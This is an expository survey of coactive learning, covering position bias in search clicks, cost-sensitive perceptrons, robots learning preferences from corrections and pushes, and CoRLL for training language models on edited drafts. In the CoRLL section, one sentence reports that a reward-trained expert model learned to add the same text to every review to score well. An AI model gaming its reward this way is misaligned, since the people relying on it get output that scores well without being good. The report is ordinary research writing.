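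In coactive learning, a click on the top result changes nothing, and only a click further down counts as an improvement. This seems to avoid the problem, but it also means that every piece of feedback contradicts the ranking on the screen. If that ranking is already the best possible, any change makes it worse, so the system can learn only from mistaken clicks. The students' clicks could not make Google's rankings worse in this way, because the rankings did not change in response to them.

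Radlinski and Joachims report how often searchers in a Google study clicked each of the top two results. Searchers clicked the lower result in 4 of 64 cases (6%) when it was less relevant than the upper one, and in 13 of 56 cases (23%) when it was more relevant. Even when the lower result was more relevant, they clicked the upper one more often, in 19 of the 56 cases.

Suppose a search engine keeps receiving the same query and has two pages to show, A and B, of which A is more relevant. When A is on top, 6% of searchers click B, and each of these clicks shifts the perceptron's weights towards B. When B is on top, 23% click A, and each click shifts the weights back by the same amount. Neither page can get more than one click ahead, because once a page leads, the engine shows it on top and can only receive feedback in favour of the other. In the long run, the shifts in the two directions must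 be equally frequent, which happens when A is on top in 79% of searches and B in 21%. The engine keeps returning to the wrong order however many clicks it collects.

In *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, Raman, Joachims and colleagues (2013) showed that existing coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when feedback is substantially biased and noisy. They addressed this by showing users slightly perturbed rankings.

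### Swapping neighbouring results

FairPairs, the earlier method of Radlinski and Joachims, shows how a small perturbation can offset position bias. For each query, the search engine takes these steps:

1. It ranks the results as usual.
2. It flips a coin to decide how to pair neighbours, either first with second, third with fourth and so on, or second with third, fourth with fifth and so on.
3. It swaps the two results in each pair with a probability of 50%.
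4. It shows the list, and records each click on the lower result of a pair as a preference for that result over the one above it.

The method ignores clicks on the upper result because people usually read from top to bottom and are less likely to have looked at the result just below the one they click.

In the example, the engine now shows each order in 500 of 1,000 searches. About 116 searchers click A when B is on top, and about 31 click B when A is on top. Searchers still favour the upper page, but each page is in the lower position equally often, so the bias affects both counts equally. A wins, and its lead tends to grow with more searches.

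Radlinski and Joachims proved that these comparisons identify the more relevant result under two assumptions. The chance of a click must depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. A result's own relevance must also affect clicks on it more than the relevance of the result above it does. They checked the second assumption by inserting the fiftieth result among the top eight on the academic search engine, which received 44,399 queries over about three months. A poor result made users slightly less likely to click the one below it, perhaps because some gave up, but the lower result's own relevance had a much larger effect.

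The swaps make the rankings somewhat worse for the user at first. No result moves by more than one place, and on average half don't move at all, but in the example A is on top in only half of the searches during the experiment, compared with 79% for the ordinary perceptron. The user benefits later, when the engine has enough evidence to stop swapping and show A every time.

Swapping less often would disrupt fewer searches, but the engine would then have to adjust its counts. If it put B on top in only 100 of 1,000 searches, A would get about 23 clicks in the lower position and B, which was there in the other 900, would get about 56, so users would seem to prefer B. Dividing each page's clicks by the number of times it was in the lower position gives the correct rates of 23% for A and 6% for B.

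Random swaps affect the perceptron's guarantee as an approximate search does. If they lower the estimated reward by at most $\varepsilon$ per round on average, the $2B$ in the bound on expected regret becomes $\sqrt{4B^2+2\varepsilon}$. This regret includes the harm the swaps do. Swapping two results with similar estimates adds little to $\varepsilon$, but swapping an excellent result with a poor one adds a lot, and adds more as the weights grow.

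Raman and colleagues proved bounds on their algorithm's average regret. They also tested it on benchmarks and with users of a live search engine, where it substantially outperformed existing methods. The live study matters most here because the bias and noise came from real users.

Another approach corrects the clicks afterwards. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, estimated how likely users are to look at each position and weighted each click by the inverse of that probability. If users look at the fourth result a quarter as often as the first, a click on it counts four times as much. The engine needs random swaps only in a small pilot experiment to estimate these probabilities. The method substantially improved results on a working search engine, but it relies on an accurate model of where people look. In simulations for *A Control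 Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), existing correction methods produced better rankings with data from randomized lists, because they could estimate the viewing probabilities more accurately.

Language models used as judges have a similar bias, since their choice between two documents can depend on which comes first. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) randomizes the order of each pair, which turns the bias into noise that averages out and avoids asking the model about every pair in both orders.

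### When improvements take work

A click takes almost no effort, but correcting a delivery route or a timetable can take many steps. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) studies problems too large for either the system or the user to find the best solution. The user can only make small local changes, such as replacing two links in a route. The goal is to reduce the number of changes the user has to make.

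The analysis assumes that the user makes a change only if it raises the true reward by at least some fixed amount $\kappa$, and stops when no such change remains. The number of changes in round $t$ is the cost $C_t$. The system must propose a solution that no single local change would improve under its own estimate of the reward. If the user then finds a worthwhile change, the estimate must be wrong, and the system can learn from the correction.

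The ordinary perceptron learns equally from all corrections. The cost-sensitive perceptron multiplies each update by the user's effort:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + C_t\,\big(\phi(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)\big).$$

For instance, if the manager in the email example deletes one apology and then cuts 50 words, that could count as two changes, and the assistant would take a step twice as large as it would for one.

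Several changes together may lead to a version that the system already rates above its proposal, even though no single change does. In that case, the system learns from the last intermediate version that it rates lower than the proposal, and $C_t$ counts only the changes up to that version. This ensures that each update adds at most $4B^2C_t^2$ to the squared length of the weights. If the user makes no mistakes, each update also adds at least $\kappa C_t^2$ to the product of the weights with the user's true weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

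$$\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t^2 \;\le\; 2B\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{4B^2\|w_*\|^2}{\kappa^2}.$$

The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Each corrected proposal has a cost of at least 1, so the limit also applies to the number of proposals the user has to correct. If $B$ and $\|w_*\|$ are 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.1, the user corrects at most 400 proposals.

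For the ordinary perceptron, Goetschalckx and colleagues proved only that the average cost is at most $2B\|w_*\|/(\kappa\sqrt{T})$, which allows the total to grow without limit. A small refinement of the proof removes most of the difference between this guarantee and the cost-sensitive version's. The bound uses all $T$ rounds, but the weights change only in rounds where the user corrects something. The user makes at least one change in each of those rounds, so the number of updates can't exceed the total cost $C$. Replacing $T$ with $C$ in the proof gives $\kappa C \le 2B\|w_*\|\sqrt{C}$, so the ordinary perceptron's total cost has the same limit as the cost-sensitive version's, $4B^2\|w_*\|^2/\kappa^2$. The cost-sensitive version keeps a smaller advantage, because its bound applies to the squared costs and so gives more weight to laborious rounds.

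The user's total effort can be finite even though regret can't, in general, fall faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The worst case for regret consists of many tiny errors, and here the user ignores any error worth less than $\kappa$. Low effort doesn't guarantee low regret, though. If a route is much longer than the best one but no replacement of two links would shorten it, the user leaves it alone and the system learns nothing.

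Goetschalckx and colleagues compared the two perceptrons on four tasks with simulated users. They also tested two "passive-aggressive" algorithms, which change the weights just enough for the improved version to score higher than the proposal by a set margin. They ran the first three tasks with and without noise, which they added by hiding some of the user's criteria from the system.

| Task | Change available to the user | Least effort for the user |
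|---|---|---|
| Path across a seven-dimensional cube | Reorder three successive moves | Cost-sensitive perceptron |
| Round trip through 20 points | Replace two links | Cost-sensitive perceptron |
| Routes for four salespeople through 40 points | Replace two links | With noise, the cost-sensitive perceptron, which did worst without noise |
| Ranking of web pages (Yahoo data) | Swap neighbours if the lower one's relevance label is at least 2 higher | Ordinary perceptron |

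The passive-aggressive algorithms did worst overall, probably because they fully correct the latest error even when it is only noise. The cost-sensitive perceptron may have done poorly for a related reason. Its first proposals are poor and need many changes, so it makes very large updates to its weights and then needs many small corrections to refine them. To test this explanation in web search, the researchers limited the simulated user to between 5 and 15 swaps per ranking, chosen at random. The cost-sensitive version then did almost as well as the ordinary perceptron. Effort can therefore be a useful signal of how wrong a proposal was, but a developer who uses it should limit how far a single correction can move the weights.

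## Correcting a robot's motion by hand

Correcting a robot arm takes more effort than clicking a link, but people who share a room with one often have good reason to do it. A robot can carry a glass of water across a kitchen along countless paths without hitting anything, and its owner will like some of them much better than others. The glass should stay upright and away from the laptop, and a heavy box shouldn't pass over the eggs. Developers can hardly list all such preferences in advance. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) had robots learn them from motions that users had improved. They first presented their algorithm, the trajectory preference perceptron, in 2013. A trajectory is the full course of a motion, including the position of every joint at each moment.

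### Why not just show the robot?

The usual alternative is learning from demonstration, in which a person shows the robot the ideal motion. This is difficult on an arm with seven joints, because the person has to set both the gripper's position at each moment and how the rest of the arm bends, and the whole sequence has to fit together in space and time. Being good at the task may not help. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites a study of an assembly task in which people's skill with their own hands had almost no correlation with their skill at guiding a robot through it. Someone who starts from the robot's proposed motion only has to fix part of it.

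Jain and colleagues worked with two robots, Baxter and PR2. An untrained robot may propose something dangerous, so users first watched each motion in a simulator. They could then improve it in several ways:

- **Re-ranking.** The robot showed its top motions on a touch screen, in order of estimated reward, and the user clicked the first one that was better than the one at the top.
- **Guiding the arm.** When a user holds Baxter's wrist, its motors cancel the arm's weight. The user could then easily move the arm to a better position at one point along the path, called a waypoint.
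- **Moving a waypoint on a screen.** PR2 has no weightless mode, so its users dragged the waypoint in a graphical interface, which they found harder.

Re-ranking takes little effort, but it limits the user to motions the robot has already found. If they are all bad, the user can only pick the least bad one. Moving a waypoint lets the user introduce a new motion.

### A score in two parts

The robot's estimate of the reward has one part for how the carried object relates to other objects, and one for the rest of the motion:

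$$R(x,y) = w_O\cdot\phi_O(x,y) + w_E\cdot\phi_E(x,y).$$

For the first part, the researchers label each object with properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. Whenever the carried object comes close to another object or passes above it, the robot records four numbers: the distance to a collision along each of three axes, and whether the other object is directly below. Each pair of properties has its own four weights, so the six properties above give 36 pairs and 144 weights. If a user moves a glass of water away from a laptop, the update changes the weights for liquids near electronics, which also affects how the robot carries a bowl of soup near a phone.

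The second part has 75 features, which describe the positions of the elbow and wrist, the tilt and shaking of the carried object, and the object's distance from nearby surfaces. The robot computes most of them separately for the beginning, middle and end of the motion, because setting a cup down requires different care from carrying it.

After each improvement, the robot updates both sets of weights as the preference perceptron does:

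$$w_O \leftarrow w_O + \phi_O(x,\bar{y}) - \phi_O(x,y), \qquad w_E \leftarrow w_E + \phi_E(x,\bar{y}) - \phi_E(x,y).$$

The perceptron's regret bound still applies, but the robot has to sample a limited number of collision-free motions and take the one with the highest score, whereas a search engine can find its best proposal by sorting. The planner adds imaginary obstacles to vary the samples. A user who moves a waypoint by hand can produce a motion that the robot didn't sample but would already have scored higher than its own proposal. The guarantee then weakens, as it does with any approximate search.

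### Household chores and a grocery checkout

Jain and colleagues tested the algorithm on 35 household tasks for PR2, such as pouring water, and 16 checkout tasks for Baxter, such as moving a knife past a customer. Experts rated 2,100 household motions and 1,300 checkout motions from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings only to evaluate the perceptron, not to train it. The table shows the rating of the motion that each method ranked first, as a share of the highest rating available. The figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, with no training on other tasks.

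| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Path planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Maximum margin planning, which treats each improvement as a demonstration | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The comparison with maximum margin planning matters most here because both methods learned from improved motions. Maximum margin planning treats each one as ideal, while coactive learning treats it only as an improvement. A robot using maximum margin planning therefore soon accumulates supposedly ideal motions that contradict one another. The method performed worse even though the researchers chose its main setting with hindsight, which favored it. The two methods also fit their weights differently, so treating improvements as ideal may not explain the whole gap in performance.

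Training on some tasks helped the robot start out better on others, even when both the object and its surroundings were new. A ranking model trained directly on the experts' ratings started out even better on new tasks, but it couldn't adapt to them. The perceptron overtook it after about five rounds of feedback.

In a user study, five students trained Baxter and two trained PR2 on ten tasks each, continuing until they were satisfied. They averaged about three re-rankings and two waypoint corrections per task, and training Baxter took about 5.5 minutes per task. They relied more on waypoint corrections for harder tasks. Jain and colleagues infer that re-ranking is easier for users, though the study did not measure how long full demonstrations would have taken.

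The five students who trained Baxter then rated the final motions on a scale that went up to 5. Their average scores for the motions they had trained themselves ranged from 3.0 to 4.4. Two of them gave higher scores to the other students' motions than to their own. Either the students had similar tastes, or the robot had learned what most people want from a checkout robot but little about each person.

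### Learning from a push

These robots learned between attempts. A robot that works beside someone should ideally also learn in the middle of a task, since the person may push it. Most robots designed for contact with people treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold it down for the whole movement.

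Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that such a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong goal. To learn from it, the robot first has to work out what motion the person wanted, because a push only shows a force at one moment. The method spreads the push along the planned motion $y$:

$$\bar{y} = y + \mu A^{-1}u.$$

Here $u$ is the force at the moment of contact and zero otherwise, and $\mu$ determines how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ links each waypoint to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping at one point. The ends of the path stay fixed.

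The robot then assumes that people tend to choose deformed motions with a high reward that stay close to the original. With some approximations, the most probable weights follow from a simple update:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(\Phi(\bar{y}) - \Phi(y)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along the motion and $\eta$ is a step size. The robot immediately replans the rest of its motion with the new weights.

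This is the preference perceptron's update with a step size, although Bajcsy and colleagues derived it from a model of human behaviour, not from regret. According to *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the longer account by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), the two methods coincide if the improved motion differs from the original at a single waypoint. But in coactive learning the user supplies the improved version, whereas here the robot constructs most of it, so a helpful push can lead to a supposedly improved motion that is actually worse. Schmittle and colleagues show that the perceptron's rate of learning extends to many kinds of feedback if what the system infers from them is α-informative. For pushes, this means that the deformed motion has to be good enough, not just the push.

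Suppose a robot carries a mug in a straight line between two shelves, both 60 cm above a table, with three waypoints in between. The owner would like the mug lower, in case it falls, and pushes the arm down by 20 cm at the middle waypoint. Losey and colleagues use a version of $A$ that penalises changes in velocity, so the waypoints on either side move half as far, and the three heights change from 60 cm each to 50, 40 and 50 cm. If one feature is the sum of these heights in metres, it falls from 1.8 to 1.4. With a step size of 1, the weight on height drops from 0 to −0.4, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the way. It will also stay low over a second table later, because the new weight applies to height anywhere on its route.

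A harder push bends the path further and so changes the weights more. A longer push also changes them more, because the robot updates them at every time step. The cost-sensitive perceptron similarly takes larger steps after corrections that require more work.

Bajcsy and colleagues asked ten people to correct the motion of a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. The robot tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in a third. Each participant worked with a robot that learned from pushes and with one that gave way to them without learning. With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the motions came closer to the goal. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it any more predictable (4.7 against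 4.9). One participant said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

These conditions were favourable because the researchers decided what the right motion was and showed it to the participants, and in each task the robot already had the relevant feature and only needed to learn one weight. A robot that ignores the meaning of every push is also easy to beat. Losey and colleagues added a harder comparison in simulation, with a robot that kept each deformed path but learned no weights. The robot that learned weights still needed fewer corrections to avoid the laptop. The researchers also tested their approximations in a task small enough for a fuller calculation. On a normalised scale, regret was 0.62 with the fast method and 0.55 with the fuller one.

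### When a push changes too much

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm so that only one thing changes. Suppose the owner also tips the mug by 9 degrees at the middle waypoint while pushing it down. The robot spreads this change along the path too, adding 4.5 degrees at each of the two neighbouring waypoints. If the robot measures tilt as a fraction of a right angle, the total change is 18/90, or 0.2. The robot's reward correctly penalised tilt from the start, with a weight of −0.5.

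| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the feature | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
| Weight after updating both features | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Weight after updating only one feature | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The ordinary update teaches the robot to carry the mug lower, but also to give lower priority to avoiding spills. The owner then has to undo the second change with more pushes, which may cause new accidents.

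Losey and colleagues propose that the robot assume each push is about a single feature. The robot could identify that feature by computing how its best motion would change if each weight changed, and picking the feature whose change best matches the push, but this is too slow to do during a motion. Instead, it updates the weight of the feature that the push changed most. This requires features on comparable scales. If the robot measured tilt in degrees, the tilt would have changed by 18 and the height by only 0.4, and the robot would conclude that its owner wants the mug tilted.

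In simulation, updating one feature instead of every feature made no difference when the person pushed perfectly. When the person tended to pull the robot towards their own body by accident, they had to correct it during 5.24 time steps on average if the robot updated every feature, and 3.56 if it updated one.

A study with twelve people had mixed results. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned significantly more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but significantly worse at learning the height, possibly because some pushes happened to change the angle more and the robot then ignored the intended change in height. Across both tasks, this robot less often learned the opposite of what the person wanted, and participants felt less need to undo its mistakes. But they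 didn't push it for less time or with less force. The researchers had told participants how each robot learned, which people at home may not know.

Neither rule helps if the push concerns something that the robot has no feature for. A robot whose only features are height and tilt will change the weight on one of them even if its owner was steering it away from a laptop. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) explains that the robot can recognise such a push because it is not an efficient way to achieve any goal that the robot can represent. The method estimates how relevant each correction is to the robot's features and learns less from those that seem irrelevant. It reduced unintended learning in a user study with a real arm, but the robot in our example still wouldn't learn about the laptop.

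### Moving the laptop instead

A person can teach the robot a missing feature by guiding its arm from where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to where it is weak. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), an existing method, trains a neural network on several such movements. But if a cup is beside the laptop, the arm moves away from both, and the robot can't determine which object mattered.

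Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest keeping the motion fixed and changing the scene. In their extended-reality system, the robot repeats its motion while the person moves virtual objects until the motion is acceptable. If moving a laptop solves the problem, the arm's speed, posture and path can't explain the improvement, because they didn't change. People can also express preferences they couldn't convey by moving the arm, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop.

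The researchers compared FERL's network with networks that also receive the type and properties of each object. They varied the number of examples and ran each test with five random seeds. When the laptop was the only object, every network could learn from arm movements to avoid it. When there was also a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid, no network could learn from arm movements that the laptop was the object to avoid. Given edits that moved the laptop away, a network that describes each object by its position relative to the gripper learned a feature close to the correct one. Networks that represent the scene as a graph of connected objects avoided too wide an area, and FERL's network couldn't link the feature to the laptop.

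The graph networks did better when the right behaviour depended on a property of an object. The robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, and these networks made almost no error when the cup was closed. The researchers taught this with equal numbers of open-cup and closed-cup movements, and marked the closed-cup movements as showing no preference.

However, Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves. A person who wants to teach the robot about the laptop may also move the cup, or move the laptop much farther than necessary. The planned user study will have to measure how often people choose to edit the scene at all. An edit also can't show that the robot should move more slowly, so the researchers intend edits to complement physical corrections. Combining pushes with speech can also clarify what a correction is about.

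### What the moment of intervention reveals

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tests whether a robot can better work out a person's goal by considering when the person chooses to correct it. In the experiment, 120 people each supervised a robot arm for an hour as it tried to put blocks into holes of the matching shape and colour. The robot sometimes aimed slightly to one side or at the wrong colour. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed script and everyone received the full bonus. The experiment yielded 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

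The researchers first trained a model to predict when people would intervene, based on seven features of the motion so far, such as how directly the arm was heading for the hole. It was more accurate than a model that used only the motion's efficiency, which much earlier work uses to explain corrections. People apparently respond to several aspects of a motion and to how it develops.

Wang and colleagues then used the timing to infer which hole the person had in mind. They combined it with where the person grasped the gripper and which way they first pulled it. For corrections in the first 90% of the motion, the combination was more accurate than timing alone or place and direction alone. When the data also included corrections from the last tenth, it did worse than place and direction alone. Timing could therefore help a robot assist with a correction that has just begun, but in this task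 it added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the right hole.

The timing of an intervention can also mislead the robot. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the researchers found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that treats every intervention as proof of a bad motion would learn incorrectly from the unnecessary ones.

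*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turned 876 of the corrections into pairwise preferences. Some pairs compare what the person did with what the robot had planned to do next. Others compare two moments before the intervention and prefer the earlier one, on the assumption that the motion was getting worse. A variant assumes instead that the motion improved up to a peak and then got worse, and the training procedure estimates when the peak occurred. A network learned from these pairs to assign a value to each state of the motion. Its loss was similar to the Bradley-Terry model's, but with a normal curve in place of the logistic function.

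Since nobody can observe how much a person values a motion, Wang and Fitzgerald instead tested how well the network inferred the person's goal and predicted how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The table shows average errors from the runs used to select the models. The goal error is the distance between the inferred probabilities and a distribution centred on the right answer, with 0 for a perfect match.

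| Source of the pairs | Error in the goal | Error in the timing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, each as a whole | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| Correction against plan, at 30 matching points | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Before the intervention, steadily getting worse | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Before the intervention, better and then worse | 0.239 | 1.109 |

The first row is coactive learning's basic inference, that the improved version is preferable to the proposal. It was the least informative about the goal, probably because averaging over a whole motion hides where the two versions differ. Comparing the same two versions point by point reduced the error by about 90%.

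The form of the value function also mattered. When it was a weighted sum of features, as in the perceptron, the error for the point-by-point pairs rose from 0.073 to 1.574. A weighted sum described what people wanted poorly, at least with these features.

A model that combined the point-by-point pairs with the steadily worsening ones did well on both tasks, but on neither was it significantly better than the stronger of the two approaches alone. It was about as accurate for people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training. However, training used the true goal of each task, which a robot in someone's home often wouldn't know. Wang and Fitzgerald also haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so we don't know whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

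## Training a language model on improved drafts: CoRLL

A weighted sum of features is an even worse fit for writing than for a robot's motion. In 2024, Tucker and colleagues replaced it with a language model. They proved a regret bound that applies to any method of learning from pairs, and used the bound to design CoRLL, the first coactive learning algorithm for large language models.

### A bound for any pairwise learner

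A pairwise learner takes the pairs from earlier rounds and produces a scoring function $h_t$, which can be a weighted sum, a neural network or anything else that gives each output a score. The system proposes the output $y_t$ with the highest score, and the user returns $\bar{y}_t$. The learner's loss on this new pair is

$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} R^*(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t) & \text{if } h_t(x_t,y_t) \ge h_t(x_t,\bar{y}_t),\\ R^*(x_t,y_t) - R^*(x_t,\bar{y}_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

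The loss of $h_t$ is the reward of the version it ranks lower minus the reward of the version it ranks higher. In the email example, the draft had a reward of −0.5 and the sent version 0.5, so a scoring function that ranks the draft higher has a loss of 1, and one that ranks the sent version higher has a loss of −1. If the two versions were almost equally good, ranking them wrongly would give a loss close to zero.

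Tucker and colleagues proved that the average regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t.$$

The proof starts from the definition of α-informative feedback with slack, which Tucker and colleagues state as an inequality. It implies an upper limit on the regret in a single round:

$$R^*(x_t,y^*_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(R^*(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - R^*(x_t,y_t) + \xi_t\Big).$$

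Since $y_t$ has the highest score of all outputs under $h_t$, the user's version can't score higher. The first case of the loss therefore always applies, and the user's improvement equals $\Delta_t$. Averaging over all rounds gives the bound. For example, if the loss averages 0.1 per round, the slack averages 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then the average regret is at most 0.3.

Shivaswamy and Joachims's guarantee for the preference perceptron follows as a special case. In that case, the score is $w_t\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and the losses add up to the user's total improvement, $w_*\cdot w_{T+1}$. The earlier proof showed that this product is at most $2B\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$. Substituting this upper bound for the sum of losses gives the second term of the perceptron's bound, $2B\|w_*\|/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$.

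The theorem leaves the hard part, keeping the total loss low, to the pairwise learner. The learner has to rank each pair before training on it, and it ranks the pair wrongly whenever the user makes a real improvement, because the system chose the draft for its high score. Its accuracy on these pairs therefore never improves, and the loss can shrink only if drafts and edits become closer in reward. Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed collection of pairs, which is therefore weak evidence about regret in coactive learning.

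Nobody has a limit on a deep neural network's total loss like the one for the perceptron, and Tucker and colleagues don't expect to find one. But average regret can still be bounded if the difference between two scores is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true difference in reward. The learner can then misrank only pairs whose rewards differ by $\varepsilon$ or less, so no loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the average regret is at most the average slack plus $\varepsilon$, divided by $\alpha$. Accuracy matters more when feedback is weak. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, for example, $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 can allow a regret of 0.5.

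### The algorithm

A language model can serve as the scoring function because it already ranks outputs by probability. If its output were restricted to two emails, the probability of the first would be a logistic function of the difference between their log-probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with rewards in place of log-probabilities. But fitting the language model directly to preference pairs tends to ruin its fluency, so CoRLL uses DPO, which keeps it close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The score of an output is then its implicit reward (the DPO reward without the rescaling term), $\beta\log\big(\pi_t(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_t$ is the model in round $t$.

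Each round has five steps:

1. The model receives a prompt $x_t$.
2. It samples $k$ responses, and the system shows the user the one with the highest implicit reward.
3. The user returns an improved version $\bar{y}_t$.
4. The system stores the pair, with $\bar{y}_t$ as the winner and $y_t$ as the loser.
5. It updates the model with a DPO step.

In the second step, suppose the assistant samples three drafts of the manager's email. Compared with the reference model, the current model is four times as likely to write the first draft, equally likely to write the second and half as likely to write the third. With $\beta$ = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.14, 0 and −0.07. The manager sees the first draft because training has raised its probability the most, even if another draft is more probable under the current model.

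Tucker and colleagues took one gradient step per batch of pairs, typically 64, rather than updating the model after every response. Some pairs in a batch may come from a slightly older version of the model. The rest of the algorithm doesn't depend on DPO. The researchers also tried IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one, and the model learned almost as well.

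### When the draft is only a sample

The theorem requires the output with the highest score, but there are too many possible texts to search for it. Tucker and colleagues argue that sampling is a reasonable substitute, because training makes high-reward responses exponentially more likely. If one response's implicit reward is 0.5 higher than another's and $\beta$ is 0.1, training has multiplied its probability relative to the other's by $e^{5}$, or about 148.

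That is less reassuring when good responses start out rare. Suppose the reference model can write 1,000 equally likely emails, and one has an implicit reward 0.5 higher than the rest. The trained model writes that email 13% of the time. Taking the best of nine samples raises the chance of finding it to about 71%. Generation then takes nine times as much compute, but the user still reads only one draft.

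The theorem still holds with sampling as long as the draft scores higher than the user's edit. If the edit scores higher, the model already ranked the two correctly but did not generate the better one. Tucker and colleagues treat such a round as giving no informative feedback. But the user has still received a poor draft, and the theorem no longer covers the regret. In the proof, the loss for that round is negative, so the bound needs an extra term equal to twice the user's total improvement over all such rounds, divided by $\alpha T$. A model could in principle rank every edit correctly and keep writing drafts that need editing. The DPO step still helps in these rounds because it makes the edit more likely relative to the draft, though the step is smaller than for a pair the model ranks wrongly.

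### An expert model in place of the user

Paying people to edit tens of thousands of drafts would have been too expensive, so Tucker and colleagues simulated the user with another language model. For each task, they trained this "expert" with DPO on preference data and used its implicit reward as the true reward $R^*$. A text has a high reward if the expert is much more likely to write it than the reference model is. CoRLL received only the improved texts, not the reward values.

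| Task | Model that learns | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | The rest of a film review, with positive sentiment |
| TL;DR | Llama 2, 7 billion | A summary of a Reddit post, up to 50 tokens |
| Helpful assistant | Llama 2, 13 billion | The next reply in a conversation, up to 100 tokens |

A token is a word or part of one. The researchers used the IMDB task mainly for detailed tests, because a small model takes little compute to train repeatedly. When only a sentiment classifier scored the reviews used to train the expert, the expert learned to add the same text to every review, so the researchers had to reward fluency as well.

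The simulated user improved drafts in one of two ways. In the first, the expert wrote several responses (five in the two larger tasks), and the simulator returned the worst one that still had a higher reward than the draft. Tucker and colleagues call this minimally informative feedback. In the second, the simulator kept the draft but had the expert rewrite its last few tokens (5 or 10 for summaries, and 10 or 20 for the assistant). This resembles an edit, though a person would fix the worst part of a text wherever it was.

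When the expert could not improve on the draft, the simulator in the noise-free experiments gave no feedback, like a user who accepts the draft. In the noisy experiments, it returned a response worse than the draft, which CoRLL treated as an improvement.

### What the model learned

The reward of the drafts rose during training on both larger tasks and with both kinds of feedback. For summaries, rewriting the last five tokens was enough to produce this gain. CoRLL also kept learning when much of the feedback was wrong. As the drafts improved, it became harder for the expert to improve them further, and the share of pairs in which the supposed improvement was worse than the draft rose to over 35% for summaries and over 45% for the assistant.

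Tucker and colleagues compared CoRLL with dueling feedback. For the dueling feedback, they had the learning model write two responses to each prompt, always marked the one with the higher expert reward as preferred, and trained on the pair with the same DPO method. For a given amount of drift from the reference model, CoRLL with minimally informative feedback reached a much higher reward than dueling feedback did.

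As a check on the expert's reward, GPT-4 judged whether the trained model's response or the reference model's was better, and which was more similar to a response by the expert. The table shows how often it favoured the trained model.

| | Coactive, no noise | Coactive, noisy | Dueling, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: better | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Summaries: more like the expert's | 85% | 83% | 75% |
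| Assistant: better | 59% | 59% | 54% |
| Assistant: more like the expert's | 92% | 87% | 83% |

The gap on summaries is fairly convincing, but the one on the assistant task could be due to chance. Each win rate averages 2,000 judgments, 20 for each of only 100 prompts, so its standard error could be as high as five percentage points.

The IMDB experiments varied one condition at a time. Choosing the best of three samples gave clearly better results than using a single sample, and choosing from nine added little. The runs with larger models used a single sample to save computation, so the second step of the algorithm had no alternatives to choose from. Tucker and colleagues expect that more samples would have helped the larger models too.

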